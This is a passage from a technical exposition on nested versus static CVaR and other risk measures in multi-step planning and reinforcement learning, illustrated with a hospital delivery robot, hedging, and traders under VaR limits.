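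Iancu and colleagues measure how tight a bound is with an approximation factor, the largest ratio of the higher measure to the lower one over all nonnegative losses. If gains were allowed, no finite factor would cover every case. For the biased coin, that bet gives a ratio of 60/48 = 1.25. A loss of 100 that occurs only when heads is followed by tails has a static risk of 24 and a risk of 36 under the enlarged set. This ratio of 1.5 is the largest possible, so the consistent measure never overstates the static risk of a nonnegative loss by more than half.

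Calculating such factors is NP-hard in general, which means that a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Iancu and colleagues prove this by linking the factor to the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. They turn the numbers into probabilities of outcomes and construct two risk measures whose ratio reaches its peak only if some group of outcomes has exactly the target probability. The problem is hard even with a single step. It is easier for some measures, such as CVaR or a static measure whose set has only a few corner points.

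### Choosing one-step levels for a limit on CVaR

Iancu and colleagues wrote a companion paper with Pu Huang in 2012 on CVaR alone, and they summarise its results. The simplest concerns a nested CVaR with one level at the first step and another at the second. It is never above the static CVaR at a given level if the product of the two one-step levels is at least that level. Nesting the 5% CVaR over two steps therefore never gives more than the static 0.25% CVaR. On the two-lift trip, these figures are 92 and about 124 minutes. (The next section follows this product over longer horizons.)

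The companion paper derives the exact form of the rectangular construction that gives an upper bound on the static 5% CVaR. The result is again a nested CVaR, but its level depends on p, the probability, seen from the start, of reaching the present state. If p is above 95%, the level is (p − 0.95) / p. Otherwise the measure is the worst case, and it stays the worst case from then on. Suppose a robot passes a series of lifts, each clear with probability 98%. The level is 5% at the start, about 3.1% after one clear lift and about 1.1% after two. After three, the robot must plan for the worst outcome of everything ahead.

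These probabilities also depend on how much detail the model includes. If the robot's state includes the time to the nearest second, hardly any state has a 95% chance of occurring, and worst-case planning begins almost immediately. Two designers with the same robot and the same limit could therefore get very different upper bounds.

Lower bounds can be much tighter. With two steps of 20 equally likely outcomes each, the best upper bound on the static 5% CVaR is the worst of all 400 trajectories, which can be 20 times the static value. The best lower bound of this type uses a level of about 22.4%, the square root of 5%, at both steps, and the static value can be at most about 4.5 times this bound. With more steps, a simple formula still gives the factor for an upper bound, but the factor for a lower bound becomes harder to calculate. The companion paper's algorithm for it takes time that grows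 like N to the power T², for N branches per step and T steps.

A designer can also multiply a lower bound by its factor to get an upper bound. In the example with 20 outcomes, 4.5 times the nested 22.4% CVaR is essentially never below the static 5% CVaR and overstates it by at most a factor of about 4.5 instead of 20. Similarly, under the Basel rules that Iancu and colleagues describe, banks multiply their ten-day VaR by three to set their minimum capital. However, scaling also inflates losses that are certain. A delay of exactly 10 minutes would count as 45, so the scaled figure is no longer a coherent measure. The method also works only for losses that are never negative.

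A designer might use both kinds of bound for the robot with two corridors. Suppose the hospital wants the 5% CVaR of the total delay to be at most 20 minutes. The robot has only a 4% chance of reaching the old lift, so the value of riding is 100 minutes under the upper-bounding measure, which uses the worst case there. The planner again picks the main corridor and the ramp, with a value of 19 minutes. Because this measure is never below the static CVaR, the plan provably meets the hospital's limit, and the planner needed only one-step calculations to find it.

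If the hospital lowers the limit to 10 minutes, every plan exceeds it under the upper-bounding measure. The designer can run the same backward calculation with the lower-bounding measure, the nested 22.4% CVaR. Under this measure, riding the old lift has a value of 12.5 minutes, compared with 20 for the ramp, and the main corridor has a value of 8.35. Since this is a lower bound, no plan can have a static CVaR below 8.35 minutes. This doesn't prove that riding the old lift is acceptable, but the designer now has only one plan to check and can calculate the distribution of its total delay directly. The plan's static CVaR is 8.84 minutes, which is within the limit and less than half a minute above the lower bound.

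## How nested caution grows with the number of steps

For longer tasks too, nested CVaR never exceeds the static CVaR at the product of the one-step levels. With five steps at 5% each, that product is about 3 in 10 million, and for some losses nested CVaR is as cautious as static CVaR at that level.

Suppose the robot loses 100 minutes only if a lift and its four backups all fail, one after another, each with a 5% chance. After four failures, the worst 5% of what can happen next is a fifth failure, so the CVaR is 100 minutes. One step earlier, the worst 5% is again a failure, which leads to that 100-minute value, so the CVaR is 100 minutes there too. The same holds at every earlier step, so the nested 5% CVaR at the start is 100 minutes, the same as if the delay were certain, although all five lifts fail on only about 3 trips in 10 million. The static 5% CVaR is 0.000625 minutes.

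If each failure has a 2% chance, every step backward multiplies the value by 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. The nested value is then only about 1 minute, but it is still 160,000 times the static value, as before. This compounding also explains why the agent in Gagne and Dayan's decision tree accepted a sure loss of 4 to avoid a small chance of losing 5.

The gap also grows when losses add up. For the trip with two independent lifts, the nested value was 92 minutes and the static value 84. With ten such lifts, the nested value is 460 minutes, or 46 per lift, while the static value is about 150. Fewer than one trip in a million is delayed by 460 minutes or more.

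### Counting the same task in finer steps

Dividing a task more finely also increases its number of steps. In *Distributional Deep Hedging*, Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026) work out the effect for a bank that has sold an option and trades at regular dates to offset the risk. In their model, the bank's hedging error, the profit or loss that remains, is the sum of N independent errors, one per trading date. The variance of the total stays fixed at σ² as N grows, so each error has a variance of σ²/N.

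Each error is then σ/√N times a variable ζ with mean zero and variance one. Since the last error is independent of everything before it, its CVaR is the same in every state, and by positive homogeneity it equals (σ/√N) × CVaR(ζ). By the translation property, adding this constant to the previous error raises that error's CVaR by the same constant. Repeating the argument back to the start gives

nested CVaR = N × (σ/√N) × CVaR(ζ) = √N × σ × CVaR(ζ),

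which grows without limit as N increases. The static CVaR converges, because the central limit theorem makes the total approximately normal. At the 5% level its limit is 2.06σ.

The table shows both measures for normally distributed errors and for fair coin tosses that win or lose σ/√N.

| Number of steps | Nested 5% CVaR, normal | Static 5% CVaR, normal | Nested 5% CVaR, coins | Static 5% CVaR, coins |
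|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06σ | 2.06σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| 4 | 4.13σ | 2.06σ | 2σ | 2σ |
| 100 | 20.6σ | 2.06σ | 10σ | 2.05σ |
| 10,000 | 206σ | 2.06σ | 100σ | 2.06σ |

The chance that a normal total exceeds 20.6σ is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. For the coins, the nested value is the worst case, in which the agent loses every toss.

Shapiro and Pichler interpret a nested value as the total price of insurance when someone buys a separate policy for each step. Good and bad steps partly cancel over a long run, but the buyer of a hundred one-step policies gets no discount for this. (A later section takes up the related case of people who judge a series of bets one at a time.)

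This growth is a practical problem because the number of steps is often arbitrary. One engineer may log a movement of a robot arm as a single action, while another logs it as a hundred motor commands. If the errors in those commands are independent, the nested risk is ten times as high for the second log, even though the arm and the nominal 5% level are the same. Cherrat and colleagues optimise the static measure because otherwise the bank's risk would depend on how often it trades.

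Dividing a run into more steps doesn't increase the nested value when the loss comes from one rare kind of accident. Suppose a ride has an average of 0.02 jams of 100 minutes each, spread evenly over N independent intervals. Each interval has a CVaR of 40/N minutes at the 5% level, so the nested value is 40 minutes for any N, the same as the static value. The growth in the table comes from small, frequent errors that mostly cancel over the whole run.

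### Relaxing the measure as steps get shorter

A designer can compensate by making the one-step measure less cautious. With 100 normally distributed steps, a nested CVaR of 2.06σ requires a one-step level of about 89% instead of 5%, so the agent would average over nearly all outcomes at each step.

According to Pichler and Schlotter (2020), in *Quantification of Risk in Classical Models of Finance*, the total risk generally converges as steps get shorter only if the risk of each step shrinks in proportion to its duration Δt. Normal fluctuations over a step have a standard deviation proportional to √Δt, so the measure's risk aversion must contribute another factor of √Δt. Pichler and Schlotter call families of measures that shrink in this way divisible.

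One risk measure is the mean plus β times the average overshoot above it. Pichler and Schlotter replace β with β√Δt, where Δt is the length of a step. The average overshoot of a normal fluctuation is about 0.4σ√Δt, where σ is the standard deviation over one unit of time, so each step adds about 0.4βσΔt. The total is about 0.4βσ times the duration of the task, however many steps it has. If β is constant instead, the nested value has no sensible limit as the number of steps grows in the standard binomial model of stock prices, where the price moves up or down by a fixed proportion at each step.

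Pichler and Schlotter also show that, for the continuous processes they study, the limit depends on the chosen coherent measure only through a single coefficient. A designer choosing between two elaborate one-step measures may therefore only be choosing the value of that coefficient.

*On Dynamic Deviation Measures and Continuous-Time Portfolio Optimisation* (2016) applies the same scaling to CVaR, multiplying the one-step CVaR of each fluctuation by √Δt. With time measured in hours, this gives 2.06σ for a one-hour task, which matches the static value. But the scaled risk grows in proportion to time, while the static risk grows with its square root. A four-hour task has a scaled risk of 8.25σ and a static risk of 4.13σ. For a quarter-hour task the figures are 0.52σ and 1.03σ, so the scaled measure is too lax. The scaling removes the dependence on step size, but the designer still has to choose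 the duration at which the two measures agree.

### A measure whose stepwise and total values agree

The exponential risk measure, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × loss)], avoids the problem altogether. A larger λ makes it more cautious. Let Z be the total loss and let R be tomorrow's exponential risk of Z, given what the agent will know then. By definition,

exp(λR) = E[exp(λZ), given tomorrow's information].

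Averaging both sides over what may happen tomorrow turns the right side into the plain expectation of exp(λZ), so E[exp(λR)] = E[exp(λZ)]. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that R and Z have the same risk today. The nested and static values are identical because the logarithm at each step cancels the exponential at the step before, leaving only an average of averages.

This gives a simple guarantee for stepwise limits. Suppose a supervisor checks before every action that the exponential risk of that step's loss, given everything that has happened so far, is at most b. Then the expected value of exp(λ × that loss) is at most exp(λb) after every history. Working backward from the last step, we can replace each loss in turn by this bound, which gives

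E[exp(λ × total loss)] ≤ exp(λTb).

The exponential risk of the total is therefore at most Tb, even if the steps are dependent and the agent chooses each action in light of its earlier losses. The same check with CVaR would limit only the nested value to Tb, and the static CVaR could be higher. For example, the coin bet from the section on repeated tests passed such a check with b = 0 but had a static CVaR of 2.5.

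A bound on the tail follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be far above its mean:

P(total loss ≥ Tb + y) ≤ exp(−λy).

For a probability of 5%, y is log(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (2015) connects limits on exponential risk with concentration inequalities, which are bounds showing that a random quantity is rarely far from its mean.

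The figure Tb + log(20)/λ is also an upper bound on the static 5% CVaR. This follows from a formula in Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*. In that formula, the exponential risk is the largest value, over all probability distributions, of the expected loss minus 1/λ times the distribution's relative entropy, a measure of how far it departs from the original. The distributions used to define the 5% CVaR multiply each probability by at most 20, so their relative entropy is at most log(20). Their expected loss therefore exceeds the exponential risk by at most log(20)/λ.

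For the ten lifts, λ = 0.025 per minute is a good choice. Each lift then has an exponential risk of 8.8 minutes, so the total has an exponential risk of 88 minutes. Adding log(20)/0.025, or about 120 minutes, gives an upper bound of 208 minutes on the static 5% CVaR. The true static CVaR is about 150 minutes, and the nested CVaR was 460 minutes.

Dividing a task into finer steps doesn't loosen the bound. If the total error has standard deviation σ, the normal error at each of N steps has variance σ²/N and an exponential risk of λσ²/(2N). These risks add up to λσ²/2 for any N. With the best λ, the upper bound on the static 5% CVaR is 2.45σ, compared with a true value of 2.06σ. However, the best λ is 2.45/σ, so a designer must know roughly how long the task will be to choose it. If the task becomes four times as long, σ doubles and the best λ halves.

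A supervisor who doesn't know the full distribution of a step's loss can still use the method. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, use Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result, to bound the exponential value of an agent's total reward. By this lemma, if a loss is confined to a range of width w, its exponential risk is at most λw²/8 above the mean. For the old lift, whose delays range from 0 to 100 minutes, that gives 34 minutes instead of 8.8, so the guarantee still holds but is much looser.

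### What the exponential measure costs

The exponential measure lacks positive homogeneity, so it is not coherent. Doubling every delay at the old lift raises its exponential risk more than sixfold, from 8.8 minutes to about 55. Cherrat and colleagues show that multiplying a loss by c has the same effect as multiplying both λ and the resulting risk by c. The choice of λ therefore depends on the size of the losses. A value that is sensible for delays of a few minutes is close to worst-case planning for delays of several days and almost the same as using the mean for delays of a few seconds.

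For heavy-tailed losses, the measure can be infinite for every positive λ. Cherrat and colleagues give the example of a bank that has sold a call option, which obliges it to deliver a share at a fixed price. If the bank sometimes holds less than one share as cover, its loss grows with the share price. In the standard price models they use, very high prices are rare but still likely enough to make the expected exponential of the loss infinite. CVaR is finite whenever the loss has a finite mean.

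In practice, researchers compute the measure from a finite set of simulated price paths, on which every loss is bounded, so the result is finite. But when the true value is infinite, the result reflects the largest losses that happen to be in the simulation, and it tends to rise as researchers add paths.

Another problem arises in the many reinforcement learning systems that discount future losses, multiplying a loss t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Jonnalagadda and colleagues compare the static exponential value of the discounted total with a nested version that uses the same λ at every step. The two generally differ when outcomes are uncertain, and for a cautious agent the nested risk is always at least as high as the static risk.

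The reason is again that the measure is not scale-invariant. The static version applies the exponential to the discounted loss, and the measure is less cautious about smaller losses. The nested version measures the risk of the full loss and then discounts the result. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the only uncertain loss is normal with mean zero and occurs 100 steps ahead, the nested risk is about 2.7 times the static risk.

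The two values agree again if λ falls to λγᵗ at step t, a schedule that Jonnalagadda and colleagues credit to Hau and colleagues. But the planner then needs a different rule for each step. With a constant λ, Jonnalagadda and colleagues' worst-case bound on the gap grows roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ), a common measure of how far ahead a discounting agent looks. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the bound about a thousandfold.

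### Why no other measure will do

Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that no other measure avoids these drawbacks and still gives the same value step by step as for the total. The theorem applies to bounded losses and to measures that are monotone, have the translation property and assign zero risk to a loss of zero.

- The measure is law invariant, meaning that today's risk depends only on the probability distribution of the loss.
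- It is time consistent.
- It is relevant, meaning that a chance of a loss with no chance of a gain always has positive risk.
- New randomness arrives at every date, fine-grained enough to produce any distribution.

The measure must then be the exponential one with a constant λ. Negative values of λ also satisfy the conditions, but they describe a risk-seeking agent. Of these measures, only the mean (λ = 0) and the worst case (the limit as λ goes to infinity) are coherent.

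The proof begins with a fair coin toss for a tiny stake. Kupper and Schachermayer add a fixed payment that brings the risk of the toss to zero, and the size of this payment determines a value of λ. By time consistency, a series of such tosses also has zero risk, even if the agent stops early according to some rule. With small enough stakes and a suitable stopping rule, the series can approximate the distribution of any bounded loss as closely as desired. By law invariance, the series and the loss must have the same risk, so the payment for one tiny toss determines the risk of every bounded loss.

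Dropping the translation property allows few alternatives. Kupper and Schachermayer show that, under some further technical conditions, the measure must still rank losses by the expected value of a fixed function of the loss, as in ordinary expected utility theory.

The theorem does not apply to nested CVaR because, as Shapiro and Pichler note, nested CVaR is not law invariant. For instance, the loss of 1 on two tails has a nested value of 1, but that value would be 0.5 if a single draw with the same 25% chance decided the loss. Nested CVaR depends on when information arrives as well as on the odds, which is why counting the steps more finely changes it.

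### What is left of time consistency as a test

Shapiro and Li restate the result for coherent measures. If the later measures must also be law invariant and coherent, only the mean and the worst case can be built up from them step by step. They conclude that if a designer may choose the later measures freely, almost any policy can be made to look time consistent. The only requirement is that no other policy is uniformly better, meaning that at every step, each alternative has some chance of doing no better than the given policy.

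The construction compares each alternative with the given policy only in outcomes where the alternative does no better. It measures the extra loss there and takes the largest value over all alternatives. The given policy has no extra loss compared with itself, so its risk is zero at every step. No other policy has a risk below zero, so the given policy is optimal at every step.

The robot at the old lift can ride or take the 20-minute ramp. The designer can justify riding by looking only at the 98% of cases in which the lift does not jam, where the ramp takes 10 or 20 minutes longer. The designer can also justify the ramp by looking only at the 2% of cases in which the lift jams, where riding takes 80 minutes longer. Each choice is time consistent under the measure the designer constructed for it.

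Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their measures depend on the given policy and are not law invariant. Shapiro and Pichler had similarly shown in 2016 that a decision maker can find an optimal policy first and then choose later measures that make it consistent. Calling a policy time consistent therefore means little unless the designer fixed the later measures in advance, for reasons unrelated to the policy.

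Even with measures fixed in advance, time consistency only guarantees that judgements at different dates agree. The nested 5% CVaR is time consistent whether the designer treats the run as one step or a hundred, yet its value rises from 2.06σ with one step to 20.6σ with a hundred. To limit the risk of the whole run, a designer needs a bound on the total loss, such as the one the exponential measure provides.

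## Planning against the risk of the total

A hospital that wants a low static CVaR can also plan for it directly if the state includes the robot's total loss so far.

### Fixing a threshold first

The method starts from the CVaR formula of the first section, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev developed. With b for the number that the formula minimises over,

CVaR = min over b of { b + E[max(total loss − b, 0)] / α }.

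The planner finds the policy with the lowest CVaR by minimising over policies as well as over the threshold b. The order of the two minimisations doesn't matter, so the planner can fix b, find the policy with the smallest expected excess over b, and repeat this for other values of b.

For a fixed b this is an ordinary planning problem, as Bäuerle and Ott showed in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (2011). They add the remaining threshold to the state. It starts at b and falls by the size of each loss. The agent pays nothing along the way, and at the end it pays the amount by which the remaining threshold has fallen below zero. The planner works backward as usual, but over pairs of a state and a remaining threshold. The best policy needs no other information about the past. (If the planner discounts later losses by a factor γ, it also divides the remaining threshold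 by γ after each step.)

### A robot that starts late

Suppose a ward hands over its samples on time on 90% of trips and 60 minutes late on the other 10%. The robot then chooses between the old lift and the 20-minute ramp. The lift has the same delays as before, including a 2% chance of a 100-minute jam. The hospital wants to minimize the 5% CVaR of the total delay, including any late handover.

With b = 60, the remaining threshold after an on-time handover is 60 minutes. The ramp cannot exceed it, but a jammed lift would exceed it by 40 minutes, which gives the lift an expected excess of 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, so the robot should take the ramp. After a late handover the remaining threshold is zero, so every further minute counts as excess. The lift adds 2.8 minutes on average and the ramp adds 20, so the robot should take the lift. The overall expected excess is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, and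 the formula gives 60 + 0.28 / 0.05 = 65.6.

| Threshold b | Best choice if on time | Best choice if late | Expected excess | b + excess / 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lift | Lift | 8.8 | 176 |
| 20 | Ramp | Lift | 4.28 | 105.6 |
| 60 | Ramp | Lift | 0.28 | 65.6 |
| 70 | Ramp | Lift | 0.18 | 73.6 |
| 78 | Ramp | Lift | 0.164 | 81.3 |
| 80 | Ramp | Ramp | 0 | 80 |

The minimum is at b = 60, so the best plan has a static CVaR of 65.6 minutes. Always taking the ramp and always riding the lift both give 80 minutes.

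A downhill search over b can miss the minimum. The last column rises after b = 60 and then dips at 80, so a planner that started at 100 and moved downhill would stop at 80 and always take the ramp. Bäuerle and Ott warn that this function is not convex in general. They also show that it can't change by more than 1 + 1/α for each unit of b, or 21 at the 5% level, so a fine enough grid of trial thresholds will get as close to the minimum as needed.

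The expected excesses don't depend on α, so the planner can reuse them for other risk levels. The best threshold is 80 at the 1% level, where the robot always takes the ramp, and 0 at the 50% level, where it always rides the lift.

### Indifferent below the threshold, risk-neutral above it

Bäuerle and Ott prove that the expected excess is zero when the remaining threshold is large enough. Once the remaining threshold is negative, the expected excess is the amount already over the threshold plus the average further loss. A planner for static CVaR therefore ignores risk in both cases.

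Suppose a jam took only 50 minutes. A robot that started on time could not exceed the 60-minute threshold whatever it did, so the lift and the ramp would have the same static CVaR. The planner could then choose either one, even though the lift takes 1.8 minutes on average and the ramp takes 20. A designer can break such ties by choosing the route with the lower mean time.

Now suppose a jam took 400 minutes. A robot that started late should still ride the lift, because this gives a static CVaR of 77.6 minutes, compared with 80 for the ramp. The lift's own 5% CVaR would be 166 minutes, so almost any stepwise limit would forbid the ride. The same robot takes the ramp to avoid the same lift when it starts on time. Caution about the total can thus permit a reckless single step, and it does so when the run is already going badly. (The next section looks at traders in a similar position.)

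The overall risk the planner accepts depends on α. Bäuerle and Ott simulated a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, winning each with probability 0.8 and gaining or losing the stake. To maximise the average of the worst 87.7% of outcomes, the gambler should stake everything each time, ending with either 160 units or nothing. To maximise the average of the worst 2.5%, the gambler should never bet. When the objective was the average of the worst 50.8%, the best policy averaged 12.3 units over those outcomes, compared with 5 for never betting and 0 for staking everything.

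### Three agents that face the same choice

If the robot that started late recalculates its 5% CVaR, it will abandon the plan and take the ramp, because the CVaR of the total delay is now 106 minutes with the lift and 80 with the ramp. The choice changes because the two calculations average over different trips. Late trips are 10% of all trips, so the worst 5% of all trips are the worst half of the late ones, and the lift adds only 5.6 minutes on average over that half. The new calculation averages over the worst 5% of late trips, which are 0.5% of all trips.

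Gagne and Dayan describe a decision tree with the same reversal. Measured in gains, one plan has a 10% CVaR of 0.7 at the start and the other has 0, so the agent starts with the first. If it reaches the second choice, the first plan's CVaR has fallen to −2 while the other's is still 0, and the agent switches to the other plan.

To see how such a switch can do harm, suppose the ward can also book a porter in advance, who always delivers the samples 70 minutes late. An agent that commits to its plan sends the robot, which takes the lift if it starts late, and achieves a CVaR of 65.6 minutes. An agent that re-plans naively also sends the robot, expecting the same CVaR. But its robot takes the ramp after a late handover, so the actual CVaR is 80, worse than the porter's 70. An agent that anticipates its later choices books the porter because it knows the robot would take the ramp.

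Robert Strotz described the same three kinds of planner in his work on consumption. In longer problems, the anticipating agent has to treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a policy that none of them would want to abandon. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) describes work that applies this approach to investors who trade off the mean of their wealth against its variance.

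The agent can commit to its plan without outside enforcement, simply by keeping its threshold. Bäuerle and Ott point out that if the agent fixes b at the start, instead of α, and updates the remaining threshold after each loss, its later choices agree with its original plan. They conflict with the plan when the agent recalculates b midway to restore the 5% level.

Bäuerle and Ott cite an argument by Alexander Shapiro that a decision shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen. This counts against keeping the old threshold, because the committed robot's choice does depend on such events. If half of all trips started late instead of a tenth, the robot should take the ramp after a late handover, even though its situation would be the same. Bäuerle and Ott answer that once b is set, the choice depends only on the present state and the remaining threshold. This is true, but the value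 of b still depends on how often trips start late.

For the hospital robot, the answer seems to depend on whose loss matters. A hospital responsible for thousands of trips has good reason to keep the threshold, but a patient whose sample is already an hour late has no reason to care how often such delays happen. Haskell and colleagues report the argument that objectives requiring commitment are easier to specify and closer to what people mean by an acceptable final outcome.

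### What the three kinds of caution look like

Gagne and Dayan compared commitment with the repeated test and the nested measure in a different grid from the one in the first section. The agent starts at the top left. It gains 3 if it leaves on the right, loses 2 if it quits on the left and loses 15 if it falls into the lava below. Any move can slip downward, and moves right slip twice as often as moves left.

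At the 18% level, the nested agent quits at once. The agent with the repeated test sets off towards the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The committed agent keeps heading for the goal even from the bottom row, next to the lava, although an agent starting there at the same level would quit.

Good luck has the opposite effect on a committed agent. Gagne and Dayan consider a task with a 5% chance of death at every step and a single reward at the end. An agent that starts at the 30% level should lower its level to about 26% after surviving one step and 22% after two. Runs that end in death at the first step make up 5 of the worst 30 percentage points. The other 25 come from the 95% of runs that survive that step, and 25/95 is about 26%.

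It is less clear which of the three versions of CVaR describes people. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-step gambling task, and it explained the choices of about 40% of them better than a model based on averages. But all three versions gave equivalent results on this task.

### A shortcut that failed

A planner might try to track the changing risk level instead of the running loss. If a state has true probability p and the worst distribution in the set behind CVaR gives it probability q, the starting level α becomes α × q/p in that state. In the robot example, the 5% level becomes 0.05 × 1/0.1 = 0.5, or 50%, after a late handover. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler proved that a static CVaR always decomposes in this way.

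Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned the rule into a planning method in 2015. It looked attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a running loss can be any size. The method was also supposed to produce a single policy optimal for every starting level. Other researchers built on it for years, and Gagne and Dayan used it to calculate the committed agent's path across the lava grid.

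*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example showing that the method can fail. CVaR here is the average of the lowest rewards, so higher is better. The agent lands in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6.

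The 50% CVaR is −14 if the agent gambles and 0 if it doesn't, so the true optimum is 0. The method of Chow and colleagues returns 4, and dividing the risk levels more finely doesn't help.

The method gives 4 because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing q, the probability that the worst distribution gives to state 1. Such an agent would take the certain 0 when q is below 0.6 and gamble when q is above 0.6, so its worst case is q = 0.6, where both actions have an expected reward of 4. A real agent never sees q and must settle on one action in state 1, and the worst distribution is then whichever is worst for that action. If the agent always takes the certain 0, its expected reward is 10 − 10q, which falls to 0 at q = 1. If it always gambles, its lowest expected reward is −14, at q = 0.4.

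Tracking the risk level for CVaR swaps a maximum over policies with a minimum over distributions, which can change the answer. The threshold method avoids this problem because it swaps two minimisations. Hau and colleagues show that tracking the risk level also works for VaR, where both operations again go in the same direction. For CVaR, it still gives the right value for a policy that ignores the risk level, so the error arises only when the planner uses the method to choose actions.

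*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) attributes the failure to contradictory requirements. In a version of the example with three actions, the method's policy starts at the 50% level, reaches state 1 at the same level, and takes the safe action. But if the agent plays safe there, the worst half of all trajectories are exactly those that pass through state 1, so the level in that state should be 100%. At that level, the same policy would take a riskier action. No assignment of levels fits both the policy and its true worst outcomes, and the method overestimates the policy's value.

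Godbout and Durand also prove that no single policy of this kind can work for every starting level. Agents that start at 25%, 50% and 75% all reach state 1 at a level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each level. They also describe running-loss planning as limited to one level, which seems too pessimistic. In that method, the best action for a given state and remaining threshold doesn't depend on α, so starting levels can't conflict in this way, and one calculation can cover them all.

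### What learning agents can use

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) uses this to learn policies for all risk levels in one run. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent is penalized only at the end, so a learning agent gets no feedback until then. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step for the excess it adds. With 60 minutes of threshold left, a 70-minute delay brings an immediate penalty of 10, and every minute after that adds 1. The penalties add up to the same final excess, so the best policy does not change.

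One test of the method used a simulated robot crossing rough terrain, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. A single run with a grid of 5,000 thresholds produced policies for CVaR levels from 1% to 100%. The robot took a short corridor at high levels and switched to a longer, safer route at around 50 to 60%. At low levels, the policies had a better CVaR than a policy trained to optimize the average.

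The guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. The bound on the error is the grid spacing times γ/(1 − γ), divided by α. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05, the bound is 1,980 times the grid spacing. In the experiment, the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer, but Muni and colleagues tested only problems small enough to store in a table.

Some rounding is hard to avoid. If the possible losses differ from step to step, the number of possible running totals can double at every step. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian, 2026) proves that calculating the exact VaR of a total is PP-hard, even with two states and only one action. The calculation is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether most cases in an exponentially long list meet some condition.

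For larger problems, researchers usually train a neural network directly on simulated trajectories. A common method learns only from the worst fraction α of trajectories, so it discards 95% of the data when α is 5%. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all trajectories but caps the good returns, so in terms of losses, every total below b counts as b. This improved on the older methods in several environments, though results in some were sensitive to the minimum cap. Cherrat and colleagues include the running profit and loss in the state of their hedging agent, and their trained policies came within 2% of reference values from dynamic programming.

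Adding the running loss matters even for agents that learn the full distribution of future returns. Many such agents apply CVaR afresh to that distribution at every step, which again repeats the test. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik that the resulting policy can be optimal for neither the static nor the nested measure. In recent theoretical work, *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) also keeps the running total for agents that learn by trial and error, and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) does so for agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

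A nested measure avoids the extra number in the state, but it is an unreliable substitute for measuring the risk of the total. *Depth or Description?* (2026) compares nested planning with planning on averages in 300 simulated problems where an agent can gather information before it acts. At a strict risk level and a lookahead of two steps, nesting improved the CVaR of the final outcome by 0.040 and lowered the mean by 0.037. With only mild risk aversion, nesting could make the worst outcomes worse. Asking a question makes the agent's prospects depend more on the answer, and the nested measure penalises that variation, so the agent asked fewer questions and took the bold action unprotected.

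## Traders under risk limits, and bets judged one at a time

The planners in the previous section chose their own measure of risk, but a bank trader usually has to find the best strategy within a limit set by someone else. Economists have shown that this strategy depends heavily on whether the limit applies to the final result or at every moment.

### One limit on final wealth

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, model a trader who cares about wealth at the end of a fixed period and can trade continuously until then. (This Shapiro is not Li and Pichler's coauthor.) A single VaR limit requires the chance of ending below some floor to be at most α. Prices move without jumps, trading costs nothing, and the trader can arrange any pattern of final wealth that the starting money can buy.

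The best strategy divides the possible market outcomes into three groups. In good outcomes, the trader acts like a trader with no limit and somewhat less money. In moderately bad outcomes, the trader ends exactly at the floor. In the worst outcomes, whose total probability is exactly α, the trader has no protection.

The trader gives up protection in the worst outcomes because it costs the most there. A dollar is worth more in a market collapse than in a boom, so insurance against a collapse is expensive relative to its average payout. Insurance that reduces a loss without bringing the trader up to the floor also doesn't help meet the limit, because ending just below the floor counts the same as ruin. The trader therefore insures only the moderately bad outcomes, and pays for this partly by leaving less money for the worst ones. When a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been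 with no limit. In the cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulate, the shortfall below the floor in these outcomes is 1% to 10% greater.

The limit also encourages gambling after a bad run. In one plotted example, the trader's final wealth is never between about 40% and 90% of the starting amount, because a result in that range would breach the limit without being cheap to fund. A trader close to the dividing line as the deadline approaches has to finish on one side or the other, so the best strategy is to hold more stock than a trader with no limit would, in the hope of getting back to the floor.

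Basak and Shapiro propose capping the expected size of the shortfall instead of its probability. Under that rule, the trader never puts a larger share of wealth into stock than a trader with no limit would. In one of their three-month examples, shortfalls in the worst 5% of outcomes are almost twice as large under the VaR limit as when the expected shortfall is capped at 1% of starting wealth.

### A limit that applies at every moment

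Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, find, contrary to earlier work, that a trader under a VaR limit always takes less risk than one without a limit and is also less likely to suffer an extreme loss. In a 2001 version, they called the earlier conclusions "incorrect", but in the published version they say only that those conclusions do not apply when the supervisor keeps re-evaluating the limit.

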